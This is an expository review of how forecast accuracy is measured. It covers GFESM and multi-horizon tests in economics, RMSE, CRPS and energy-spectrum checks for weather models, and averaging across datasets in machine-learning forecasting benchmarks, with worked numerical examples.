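The *Journal of Forecasting* printed comments by twelve economists on the 1993 paper (Baillie, Diebold and colleagues, 1993, in *On the Limitations of Comparing Mean Square Forecast Errors*). One of them, Robert Engle, objected that GFESM gives more weight to one-step errors than other measures do. Hendry and Martinez reply that one-step errors determine the whole ranking only when the forecaster knows the model's true parameters, and that they then also determine the ranking on pooled MSE. When parameters must be estimated, or the variance of the shocks changes, the longer horizons add information.

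### Armstrong and Fildes object

Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, argued that Clements and Hendry had judged error measures by a single property and ignored other important criteria. An earlier comparison by Armstrong and Collopy had used several, including reliability and protection against outliers. Armstrong and Fildes also thought that the simulation study had no obvious relationship to real data. They saw little reason to build a new measure on MSE, because earlier studies had found it a poor basis for comparing methods.

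The complaint about simulations doesn't affect the central result, which is algebraic. Simulations can't show how often rankings switch in practice, though. The complaint about MSE is partly right. GFESM removes the problem of units, which was one reason RMSE did so badly in the M-competition data, but it still squares the errors, so a single recession can dominate it.

The point about other criteria is the strongest, and Hendry largely accepts it. He calls invariance useful for getting a unique measure for a given model, but "not compelling". He also notes that forecasters often report several measures.

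### Too few forecasts

GFESM also needs a lot of data. The estimate is zero for every model if there are more combinations of variable and horizon than origins. For example, with one origin and two horizons, errors of 2 and 3 give MSEs of 4 and 9 and a product of errors of 6, so GFESM is 4 × 9 − 6² = 0. Any other pair of errors would also give zero. The M5 competition had 28 horizons and a single origin, so every team would have had a GFESM of zero on every series.

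A forecaster with three variables and eight quarterly horizons has 24 combinations of variable and horizon, and needs at least six years of quarterly forecasts to estimate GFESM. Even then the estimate is too low on average. Hendry and Martinez list 17 earlier applications, one of which had ten combinations and only ten observations. In another, Hoffman and Rasche had up to 80 combinations and as few as 28 observations. They got round the problem by assuming that errors in different variables were uncorrelated, which discards some of the information that GFESM was meant to capture.

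Hendry and Martinez propose a different way to estimate the GFESM. They split the forecast errors into two groups, use one to find the main patterns of correlation and the other to measure how much the errors vary along each pattern, and average over many such splits. They tested this method on simulated forecasts of two variables at four horizons, with six observations. After an adjustment for the number of horizons, the true GFESM was 1.21 and the ordinary estimate was 0.00. The new estimate was 1.09 when the first group was small, 0.35 when it was medium-sized and 0.02 when it was large.

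So the result depends heavily on a setting the forecaster has to choose. The repaired estimate is also no longer exactly the same for levels and changes, although that equality was the reason for using GFESM.

### Tests of the whole path

A path forecast is the full sequence of forecasts from one step ahead to the last horizon. In Martinez's example, emergency managers use a hurricane's projected path to decide when and where to order evacuations. Jordà and Marcellino, in *Path forecast evaluation*, show how to draw a confidence region around a whole path that allows for the correlation between its steps. Later tests compare the paths of two models.

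Testing each horizon separately can give confusing results. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, compared two ways of forecasting the earnings of production workers 2 to 24 months ahead. Iterated forecasts work like the recursive model in the M5 tests, while direct forecasts use a separate model for each horizon. Direct forecasts had the lower MSE at most of the 23 horizons, but only six differences were statistically significant. Iterated forecasts had the lower MSE at six of the other horizons, probably by chance.

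Quaedvlieg proposes two tests that cover all the horizons together. The test for uniform superiority checks whether one model is better at every horizon. It uses the smallest Diebold-Mariano statistic across the horizons, so the result depends on the model's weakest horizon. The test for average superiority averages the differences in loss, like the eight-horizon test in the second section, but the user has to choose the weights. On 170 American macroeconomic series, the joint tests gave stronger evidence for iterated forecasts than separate tests had. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, have since worked out how the uniform test's statistic behaves in large samples when neither model is better, so that the test keeps to its stated false positive rate.

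The disagreement between levels and growth remains under these tests. With enough data, the uniform test would show that A is better than B on growth. On levels, neither model is better at both horizons, and the average test with equal weights would favour B.

Martinez's test ranks the models the same way on levels and growth rates. It scores the whole path of errors with a joint probability density. If the density is normal and every horizon has the same weight, the test compares the logarithms of the two models' GFESMs. It also works with unequal weights, which apply to the part of each error that earlier errors don't predict. The variances of these parts in the first and second quarters are 1 and 1 for A, and 1.2 and 0.9 for B. A is ahead with equal weights, but doubling the weight on the second quarter puts B narrowly ahead on both levels and growth. The forecaster still has to choose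 how much weight to give each horizon.

Martinez used the test on forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates from the Federal Reserve's staff, a survey of professionals and several economic models. Correlations between errors at different horizons drove the overall differences in accuracy, widening the gap for some models and narrowing it for others. For Hurricane Irma in 2017, the official track forecast was the best overall, but other methods matched or beat it under some weightings of the horizons.

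### What to write beside an RMSE

Most forecasters will keep reporting RMSE by horizon, which is easier to interpret than a determinant. For economic series, they need to give the unit and say whether the errors are in levels or growth rates, because both kinds of error can be in per cent.

Even "GDP growth" is ambiguous. Suppose the logarithm of GDP is a random walk with a known average growth rate, and the forecast of each quarter's growth has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6%. The same forecasts then have these RMSEs, all in per cent:

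| Quarters ahead | Growth in that quarter | Growth over the four quarters to then | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The errors in one column are flat across horizons, those in another rise up to a year ahead and then level off, and those in the third keep rising. A reader who sees only the flat column might conclude that the economy is as easy to forecast three years ahead as three months ahead. Converting quarterly growth to an annual rate, as American statisticians usually do, changes every figure in the flat column to 2.4.

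Models can also rank differently on annual and quarterly growth. In a forecast two quarters ahead, annual growth covers four quarters, two of which the forecaster already knows. The error in annual growth is therefore the same as the error in the level, and B beats A on annual growth but loses on quarterly growth.

The forecaster can choose between scoring levels and growth rates by asking what users lose when the forecast is wrong. A finance ministry estimating its tax revenue in two years needs to know the level of GDP. A central bank with a target for annual inflation needs to know the change in prices over four quarters. Hendry notes that macroeconomists rarely know these losses well enough to derive an error measure from them. An author writing for unknown readers can instead publish RMSEs for both levels and quarterly growth at each horizon, so that readers can see whether the ranking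 changes.

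## Weather models: the lowest RMSE and the smoothest forecast

Weather services avoid the economists' dispute over levels and growth rates because they score the same variables in the same units and publish a separate RMSE for each horizon. But the RMSE of a forecast several days ahead depends on both how much information the forecast contains about the coming weather and how smooth its maps are. A model can lower its RMSE by leaving out storms whose location it cannot predict exactly.

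### Scoring a forecast of the whole globe

A global model forecasts temperature, wind, pressure and other variables on a grid that covers the Earth. Forecasters compare each forecast map with an analysis, which is an estimate of the real state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short model forecast. For each variable and horizon h:

RMSE(h) = √(the average of w × error² over all grid points and start times)

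The weight w is proportional to the area of the grid cell, because cells between lines of latitude and longitude shrink towards the poles.

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's benchmark for global forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. The benchmark covers forecasts started at midnight and noon, Universal Time, on every day of 2020, on a grid with points every 1.5 degrees. The RMSE at one horizon therefore summarises about 21 million errors, from 732 forecasts at 29,040 points each.

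The benchmark compares physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air, with machine-learning models, which learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5 (ECMWF's reanalysis of the weather since 1940). The main baseline is HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

Rasp and colleagues write that no measure or set of measures can fully describe a good forecast, since every use has slightly different requirements. Google Research's benchmark website, *WeatherBench 2*, gives the example of one user who worries about wind gusts and another who cares about average temperatures. According to Google Research's *FAQ*, the benchmark doesn't designate a current best model.

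Instead it has headline scores for eight variables. Four are at altitude, such as temperature about 1.5 km up, and four are at or near the surface, such as wind speed and rainfall. Single forecasts get an RMSE for every variable except rainfall. Ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, get a CRPS for all eight:

CRPS = average distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the distribution

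Suppose a forecast gives 10°C and 14°C an even chance and the outcome is 13°C. The forecast values are on average 2 degrees from the outcome, and two independent draws from the forecast are on average 2 degrees apart. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, which is 1 degree. For a single-valued forecast the second average is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error, and the mean CRPS a benchmark reports for such forecasts is their MAE.

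Rainfall needs a different measure because it is so skewed that RMSE strongly favours unrealistically smooth maps. WeatherBench 2 uses the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS), which sorts days into dry, light rain and heavy rain and gives each kind of mistake a cost that depends on the local climate. At a place where half the days are dry, the formula gives these costs:

| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
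| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light rain | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy rain | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The benchmark sets the categories so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. Here, half of days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. Forecasting light rain every day then gives an average penalty of ½ × 1 + ⅙ × 3 = 1. Forecasting dry weather or heavy rain every day gives the same penalty, so a forecaster gains nothing by hedging with the same category every day.

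HRES had the best SEEPS score for rainfall of the models that Rasp and colleagues compared, and smoother forecasts such as the average of ECMWF's ensemble did worse. When they scored the same rainfall forecasts with RMSE, the order of the models reversed. They advise caution with the rainfall scores, because ERA5 often differs from rain gauge measurements.

### The double penalty

Meteorologists call the reason for this the double penalty. Suppose a storm will add 20 m/s to the wind at one of four equally likely towns and nothing at the other three. A forecaster who puts the full storm at the wrong town is off by 20 m/s there and 20 m/s at the town where it struck. The squared errors total 800, compared with 400 for a forecaster who predicted no storm.

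The expected scores over the four towns are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full storm at one town | 12.2 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 5 m/s extra at every town | 8.7 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| No storm | 10.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s |

The forecast of a weak wind over all four towns has the lowest RMSE because it is the mean of the possible outcomes, although nobody will ever observe it. The forecast with no storm has the lowest MAE because the median is zero at every town. The only forecast that contains a realistic storm has the highest RMSE.

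Small features suffer most. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, treat a weather pattern as a wave of amplitude A. If the forecast has the right wave in the wrong place, then

MSE = A² × (1 − cos(shift)), where one full wavelength is a shift of 360°

A position error of 50 km shifts a 200 km wave of amplitude A by a quarter of its wavelength, or 90°, which gives an MSE of A². The same error shifts an 8,000 km wave of the same amplitude by only 2.25°, and the MSE is about 1,300 times smaller. Leaving a wave out of the forecast gives an MSE of A²/2, which is lower than the MSE of a misplaced wave when the shift exceeds 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength.

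A machine-learning model trained to minimise squared error therefore keeps the large patterns whose positions it can predict and fades out the small ones whose positions it can't. It fades out more of them as the horizon lengthens. Physics-based models don't do this, because their equations produce full-strength storms whether or not the positions are right.

ECMWF's ensemble average has a lower RMSE than HRES from about two days ahead for pressure and temperature, and from about 12 hours ahead for wind and humidity, which vary over shorter distances. The single-forecast machine-learning models that Rasp and colleagues tested had a lower RMSE than the ensemble average for the first three to six days. After that, the ensemble average had the lowest RMSE, and by then it was also the smoothest forecast.

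*Forecast verification using information and noise*, from ECMWF, notes that most scores depend on how much a forecast varies as well as on its true skill. This makes it hard to compare traditional single forecasts with ensemble averages or with machine-learning forecasts, which are usually smoother than reality.

### WP-MIP and the Chinese model

The World Meteorological Organization's Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project tested how much this matters among the models that weather services are developing. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 ten-day forecasts, started every three days through 2024, from models at 11 institutions. The forecasts cover 2024 because many machine-learning models had trained on data up to 2022. Each institution could start its model from its own analysis, from ECMWF's, or from each in turn, which helps to separate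 the quality of a model from that of its starting point.

The main RMSE results are for temperature at a pressure of 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 5.5 km up. ECMWF's model was the most accurate of the physics-based models when each started from its own analysis. When all of them started from ECMWF's analysis, the German weather service's model was indistinguishable in accuracy from ECMWF's. Several machine-learning models that copy the design of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, had about the same RMSE as ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own machine-learning model had a lower RMSE.

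Beyond day 7, the China Meteorological Administration's machine-learning model had the lowest RMSE. Its developers had fine-tuned it to minimise squared errors up to ten days ahead. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that it achieved its low error by suppressing detail that nobody can predict at that range, and that its forecasts resemble an ensemble average.

The German weather service trained its machine-learning model only on forecasts three hours ahead, so smoothing did little to reduce its training error. The model's RMSE grew faster than that of the other machine-learning models, but it kept more small-scale variation than any of them. Its finer grid and more detailed training data also helped preserve that variation, so the training horizon may not explain the whole difference.

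WP-MIP also includes hybrid models, which run a physics-based model and steadily pull its patterns longer than about 2,000 km towards a machine-learning forecast. The physics-based model fills in the smaller detail. The Canadian and British hybrids matched the RMSE of ECMWF's physics-based model, but at nearly every horizon their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 K higher than that of the machine-learning forecasts guiding them.

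Restoring the detail probably causes most of that gap. Suppose a guide has an RMSE of 2 K, and a hybrid adds detail that has a standard deviation of 0.8 K and is unrelated to the real detail. The hybrid's RMSE is then √(2² + 0.8²) = 2.15 K. The added detail is realistic in size, but some of it is in the wrong place.

Which forecast is better depends on its use. Someone who needs the expected temperature at one place nine days ahead should prefer the smoother model, but it would mislead a forecaster who wants to know how strong a storm could become. WP-MIP contains only single forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese model would also beat a real ensemble average, which is a fairer comparison for a smooth forecast.

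### The energy-spectrum check

RMSE can't separate skill from smoothing, so McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also measured the smoothing directly. They took the forecast winds at 250 hPa, near the height of the jet stream, ten days ahead. They split each wind map into waves of different lengths, much as an equaliser splits sound into pitches, and calculated the kinetic energy in each. For wavenumber k, which is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, they calculated

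γ(k) = √(the average over forecasts of forecast energy / analysed energy)

A value of 1 means waves of that length are as strong in the forecasts as in ECMWF's analysis. A value of 0.5 means they have half the amplitude and a quarter of the energy.

Most physics-based models had roughly the right energy down to wavelengths near the limit of their grids. The exception was the Brazilian model, whose numerical method damps a wide range of waves. Every machine-learning model had far too little energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km, and the Chinese model's energy was already too low at 8,000 km, the size of the largest weather systems. The hybrids mostly matched the physics-based models they are built on, but lost some energy near the cut-off where the machine-learning guide takes over.

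Garg and colleagues' results support the view that the training target causes most of the smoothing. They ran ten machine-learning models of very different designs. All seven trained on squared error lost energy at short wavelengths, and the loss spread to longer waves as the horizon increased. Five days ahead, their waves of about 500 km had half the energy of the real ones, and by day 15 the same was true of waves of about 1,300 km. The other three models kept their small-scale energy. Two of them were trained on versions of the CRPS. The third, Atlas, was trained by a method that generates random samples, and it had too much small-scale energy.

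Changing the target can also repair an existing model. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) splits the squared error into a part from waves of the wrong strength and a part from waves in the wrong place, so that a model no longer scores better by weakening a wave it can't place. According to Garg and colleagues, retraining GraphCast this way reduced the smallest pattern it can represent properly from 1,250 km to 160 km.

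A forecast can have the correct spectrum and still be inaccurate. The analysis for the same date last year would have almost exactly the right energy at every wavelength but would be useless as a forecast. Rasp and colleagues treat a matching spectrum as necessary for realism but not sufficient. Checking the spectrum alongside the RMSE shows which models got a low error by removing energy.

### GraphCast against Pangu-Weather

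In 2024, Brenowitz and colleagues used a different method to find out how much of a model's lead came from smoothing. They compared GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from Huawei, and with HRES on forecasts for 2018. Both machine-learning models had lower RMSE than HRES on single forecasts, and GraphCast had the lowest, by a margin that grew with the horizon.

They then turned each model's archive of single forecasts into ensembles. For a forecast five days ahead, they combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals from seven to three days beforehand. Nobody could issue such an ensemble in real time, because some of its forecasts start less than five days ahead, but the method is the same for every model.

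GraphCast's lead disappeared. The three models were nearly tied on the RMSE of the ensemble average and on CRPS, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa level at many horizons.

The likely reason is that training had already partly averaged GraphCast's forecasts. Its developers had minimised its errors over forecasts of up to three days, which pushes a model towards the mean of the possible outcomes. Averaging nine independent runs of a perfect but unsmoothed model cuts its long-range RMSE by about a quarter, for the reason given in the second section, while a model that already forecasts the mean gains nothing from averaging.

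Brenowitz and colleagues tested this explanation by training several versions of one machine-learning model to minimise errors over periods from a single six-hour step to three days. The longer the period, the lower the RMSE of single forecasts. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble average improved much less, because the members of the ensemble became too similar.

Since then, developers have moved towards models that produce ensembles directly. GraphCast's successor, GenCast, dropped the long training period and generates random samples of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than ECMWF's, and that of WeatherGen, a model of the GenCast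 type, was 17% lower. Statistically correcting ECMWF's ensemble lowered its CRPS by 14%. The averages of the machine-learning ensembles also had lower RMSEs.

These models do more than predict a smooth average. Of the heat records set in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, depending on the horizon, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The smoothing that made GraphCast look better than it was in 2024 is no longer a property of machine-learning weather models in general, only of those that produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise average error.

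### Scoring only the days that set records

The same mismatch affects studies of extreme weather. Several concluded, mostly from the errors of single forecasts on days that set heat records, that physics-based models predict record heat better than machine-learning models do. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, and Wessel and colleagues both object that selecting these days favours forecasts that run too hot.

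Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. A forecaster who gives the mean, 38°C, has an RMSE of 1.6 degrees, and one who says 40°C has an RMSE of 2.6. If the record is broken, the first is wrong by 2 degrees and the second is exactly right. Scoring only record-breaking days therefore ranks the worse forecaster first.

Wessel and colleagues found this pattern in real forecasts. On record days, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower RMSE, although both came from the same physical model.

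Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every day but counting only the part of each forecast distribution beyond the old record. For record heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble by 21% on this score. On the ordinary CRPS, calculated only for days when records fell, the same forecasts were 3% worse than ECMWF's. Almost all of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. That is a real skill, but readers who want to know how well a model predicts the heatwaves that do arrive also need the CRPS for record days.

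### Rankings by horizon and by measure

In Garg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of the ten models, the ranking changed as the horizon lengthened. At some horizons it also depended on whether they used RMSE or the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. Halving every departure in a forecast changes its RMSE but not its anomaly correlation, while removing only the unpredictable detail improves both.

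Garg and colleagues respond by combining six measures into one overall score, which WeatherBench 2 deliberately avoids doing. Their ranking hardly changed under five different sets of weights, but another choice of six measures might give a different order.

A model's lead can also shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens. On the score for record heat, the four machine-learning ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, but 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. The two-day figures alone would overstate the advantage for someone planning a week ahead.

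### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the weather at every grid point, so each RMSE depends on the analysis that stands in for the truth. The two most common choices are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts its forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the same forecasts of land temperature, two days ahead in 2020, against both:

| Model | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against ECMWF's operational analysis |
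| --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 1.60 K | 0.96 K |
| GraphCast | 0.98 K | 1.36 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 K | 1.33 K |
| FuXi | 1.02 K | 1.41 K |

The forecasts are the same in both columns, but HRES moves from last to first, and Pangu-Weather, the weakest of the three machine-learning models against ERA5, becomes the best of them.

Each model scores best against the dataset whose systematic errors it shares. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned from ERA5, including its systematic errors near the ground, and started their forecasts from it. HRES shares its systematic errors with the operational analysis. WeatherBench 2 therefore scores physics-based models against their own analysis and models trained on ERA5 against ERA5. Under that convention, HRES and GraphCast have nearly equal errors of 0.96 and 0.98 K, but these are measured against different datasets.

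The differences between the analyses matter most in the first days and less as the models' own errors grow, although Rasp and colleagues note that they last longer for temperature near the ground. They also affect comparisons between ensembles. Against ERA5, all four machine-learning ensembles had a lower CRPS for land temperature than ECMWF's ensemble. Against the operational analysis, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was still 31% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the other three were 43% to 61% worse. Of the four, only WeatherNext 2 had been fine-tuned on the operational data.

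ERA5 gives its users another advantage. Its estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, whereas the operational analysis uses observations from only up to three hours later. A model that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore has some information about the weather after its forecast origin. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's RMSE differed by up to 5% between start times with the longer and the shorter look-ahead.

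Scoring each model against its own analysis is riskier when a machine-learning system also produces the analysis. *HealDA* (2026) shows that a smooth analysis is easier to forecast, so a system scored against its own smooth analysis looks better than it is. In the extreme case, a system whose analysis was the long-run average every day could forecast that analysis perfectly. Changing the verifying data shifted the apparent skill of an ensemble by 12 to 24 hours, about as much as the differences that developers report between competing systems. The paper recommends scoring every system against one fixed dataset that does not come from a machine-learning model.

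Some results hold up when the reference data change. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) scores how well forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme events. It rescored the American physics-based model against that model's own analyses instead of ERA5, and the overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3, still below the machine-learning models, which had scored between 35.5 and 46.0. In WP-MIP, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues calculate every error against analyses from five centres and give each equal weight. This reduces the advantage a model gains from being scored against its own analyses. Wessel and colleagues checked their findings against weather stations, whose measurements don't come from any model.

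### Probabilistic scores for single forecasts

Even with the same verifying data, RMSE may be unfair to a physics-based model. Gneiting had earlier proposed announcing the measure in advance, but only a machine-learning model can be retrained to minimise it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, the potential CRPS, that corrects every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them.

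The first step uses the test's own forecasts and outcomes to turn each single forecast into a probability distribution. It chooses the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject only to the rule that a higher forecast can never get a lower distribution. The second step reports that average CRPS.

Suppose a model forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 16°C on four days, and the outcomes are 11, 15, 13 and 20°C. The first and last days are in the right order, so the first day's distribution puts all its probability on 11°C and the last day's on 20°C, and both have a CRPS of zero. The middle two outcomes are in the wrong order, so both days get an even chance of 13 and 15°C, and each has a CRPS of 0.5°C. The potential CRPS is the mean of the four scores, 0.25°C, while the MAE of the original forecasts is 2.25°C. A model that forecast 5, 6, 7 and 8°C would have the same potential CRPS, because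 it puts the days in the same order.

Gneiting and colleagues showed what this does in a simulation where several forecasters had identical information but reported different features of the distribution:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Score for the 90% quantile | Potential CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

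A different forecast scores best on each of the first three measures, and the potential CRPS gives all three forecasts the same score. The potential CRPS is roughly the counterpart, for a whole distribution, of Mayer and Yang's potential skill score for RMSE, but it allows any correction that preserves the order of the forecasts, not only a linear one.

On WeatherBench 2 data, GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than Pangu-Weather and HRES for sea-level pressure, temperature and wind near the ground, at every horizon from one to ten days. All three models started from the operational analysis, which was also used to verify them. Pangu-Weather generally did better than HRES on pressure and wind and worse on temperature. When GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 instead, the temperature ranking depended on the verifying data, so using potential CRPS doesn't remove that dependence.

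GraphCast's clear win seems to conflict with the tie that Brenowitz and colleagues found. The two studies used different years and mostly different variables, but they also handled smoothing differently. The potential CRPS can undo a uniform weakening of the forecasts at one place, but it can't smooth out a storm that a sharp model has put in the wrong town. Averaging nine forecasts does much of that smoothing. A model that learned to average during training therefore probably keeps some of its advantage under the potential CRPS.

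For HRES, the measure came very close to the CRPS of ECMWF's full ensemble, slightly too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days. This suggests that it is a reasonable estimate of the CRPS a weather service could achieve by building a probabilistic forecast on a given model.

Like Mayer and Yang's correction, this one uses the outcomes it is scored on, so with few cases it makes the model look better than it is, as the two perfect days in the example show, though Gneiting and colleagues had about 730 forecasts for each grid point. They also score one variable at one place at a time, so a model could score well even if its maps contained no realistic storms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds a weighted version of the method for extremes. Gneiting and colleagues think it is better in principle to announce the measure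 in advance, and offer their method for cases where that would put some competitors at a disadvantage.

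## Machine-learning benchmarks: averaging errors over datasets and horizons

WeatherBench 2 scores each variable and horizon separately and names no overall winner. Machine-learning researchers who build general forecasting models usually want one, so they test each model on electricity, traffic, weather and other data at several horizons, average the errors, and present the model with the lowest average as the state of the art.

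### The standard long-horizon test

Most papers on long forecasts use a test that became standard after the 2021 paper on Informer, a neural network. Researchers take a few public datasets, such as readings from electricity transformers (the ETT datasets), and hold back the last part of each one for testing. They standardise every series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The model then forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps from many origins, and the researchers report an MSE and an MAE for each dataset and horizon.

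These benchmarks use "horizon" in an unusual sense, because the 720-step score pools the errors of every step from 1 to 720. The first 96 steps therefore count in all four scores, and averaging the scores gives them 48% of the weight, although they make up 13% of the range. This partly offsets the larger errors at long range.

The step counts are also the same for most datasets, whatever the time between readings, so 720 steps cover seven and a half days of 15-minute transformer readings but almost two years of daily data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) object that a sensible horizon depends on the application and on how often the data arrive.

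### What standardising leaves in

A model that always forecasts the mean has an MSE of about 1 on standardised data if the test period varies as much as the training period. Any other model's MSE is then about one minus its skill against the mean forecast. Standardising removes the units but not the differences in difficulty between series. A good model may reach an MSE of 0.05 on a series with a strong daily cycle, while the best possible model may reach 0.9 on a nearly unpredictable one.

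Suppose two models have these MSEs on an easy and a hard dataset:

| Model | Easy, 96 steps | Easy, 720 steps | Hard, 96 steps | Hard, 720 steps | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.438 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.435 |

Q has the lower average error, even though its error is twice P's on the easy dataset and only 10% lower on the hard one. The hard dataset accounts for 91% of P's total error. Its 720-step score alone accounts for 57%, although P is no better than the mean forecast there. Without that score, P would have had the lower average, 0.25 against Q's 0.28.

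### The "metric monoculture"

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, print a typical results table for three unnamed methods from 2025 on two electricity-transformer datasets, ETTm1 and ETTm2. On ETTm1, method A has the lowest MSE and method B the lowest MAE at all four horizons. On ETTm2, B is best on both measures at every horizon. Yet A has the lowest MSE averaged over the eight results, 0.321 against 0.324 for B. Its lead over B at 720 steps on ETTm1 is enough to cause this, since that lead is 0.027 and B's four leads on ETTm2 add up to 0.020.

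Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto call the habit of judging models by average MSE and MAE on a few datasets a "metric monoculture". They ask what has truly improved when a model reduces MSE by 0.003. They think if such small reductions count as progress, researchers will design models to achieve them, and the models may become specialised to the test datasets.

Their evidence is illustrative. Besides the table, they plot the best, the worst and a typical forecast of transformer oil temperature by DLinear, a simple linear model, and do the same for several neural networks. The plots show how much accuracy varies between origins, which the average hides. But they don't show how often a different measure would change the ranking, or whether models with a low MSE serve users badly, so the claim about incentives is plausible but unproven.

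They propose judging forecasts on three things:

- closeness to the outcomes, using scaled errors such as MASE and probabilistic scores such as the CRPS
- whether the forecasts keep the trend and seasonal pattern of the data
- usefulness for a decision, such as planning operations when an error in one direction costs more

They also want authors to publish the distribution of errors over individual forecasts, and to say under what conditions a model succeeds or fails.

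Their claim that MSE and MAE penalise a model for deliberately smoothing over isolated outliers is doubtful. A model can't match an unpredictable outlier, and MSE rewards smoothing, as the weather models showed. A check on trend and seasonality would help in the same way as the energy-spectrum check, but a copy of last year's data would pass both.

Brigato and colleagues, whom Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite, found that no model consistently beat the others across all datasets, horizons and kinds of series in the long-horizon test. If that is right, the model with the lowest average error is often the one that suits the hardest datasets in the collection.

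### Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast

Since about 2023, many researchers have turned to pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models. Developers train such a model once on a huge collection of series, and it then forecasts new series without further training. Testing these models requires many varied datasets, which makes the averaging problem worse. The main public leaderboards include GIFT-Eval (23 datasets), fev-bench (96) and TIME (50), which Qiao and colleagues built from data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

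TIME has 98 tasks, each consisting of one dataset at one horizon, and follows a scoring method from GIFT-Eval. For each task, Qiao and colleagues average a model's MASE over all origins, series and steps, then divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE. They take the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks, as in Davydenko and Fildes's AvgRelMAE. They do the same with the CRPS. A score below 1 means that the model does better on average than the seasonal naive forecast.

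The same method applied to the MSEs of P and Q reverses their order. If the seasonal naive forecast has MSEs of 0.20, 0.25, 1.20 and 1.60, P's ratios are 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.63, and its score is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for Q. The hard dataset no longer dominates the score, because a 10% improvement counts the same on every task.

The choice of reference forecast also can't change the order of the models. Replacing the seasonal naive forecast with another would multiply both scores by the same factor, so P's would still be 25% lower than Q's. With M4's combined score, a different reference could change the order. Even when the order is fixed, the reference affects the size of the scores. Qiao and colleagues found that most models beat the seasonal naive forecast by more on series with strong trends, which that forecast can't follow.

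### What the leaderboards still hide

The ratios remove differences in difficulty between tasks but not within them. Each task's MASE is an ordinary average over forecast steps, so later steps, which have larger errors, still count for more. It is also an average over series, so a series with an almost flat past can still dominate a task's score.

The definition of a task also determines how much weight each dataset gets. In TIME, each frequently sampled dataset supplies three tasks, with a short, a medium and a long horizon, and each of the others supplies one. If all 50 datasets follow this rule, 24 of them supply 72 of the 98 tasks. When Qiao and colleagues weighted every variable equally instead of every task, the rankings changed significantly. They call the right level of averaging an open question.

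Very small ratios can also have too much influence on the geometric mean. A model that gets one hundredth of the seasonal naive forecast's error on a single task lowers its score over 98 tasks by almost 5%, even if the task is trivially easy. Some researchers use a shifted geometric mean, which limits this effect by adding a small constant to each ratio before averaging.

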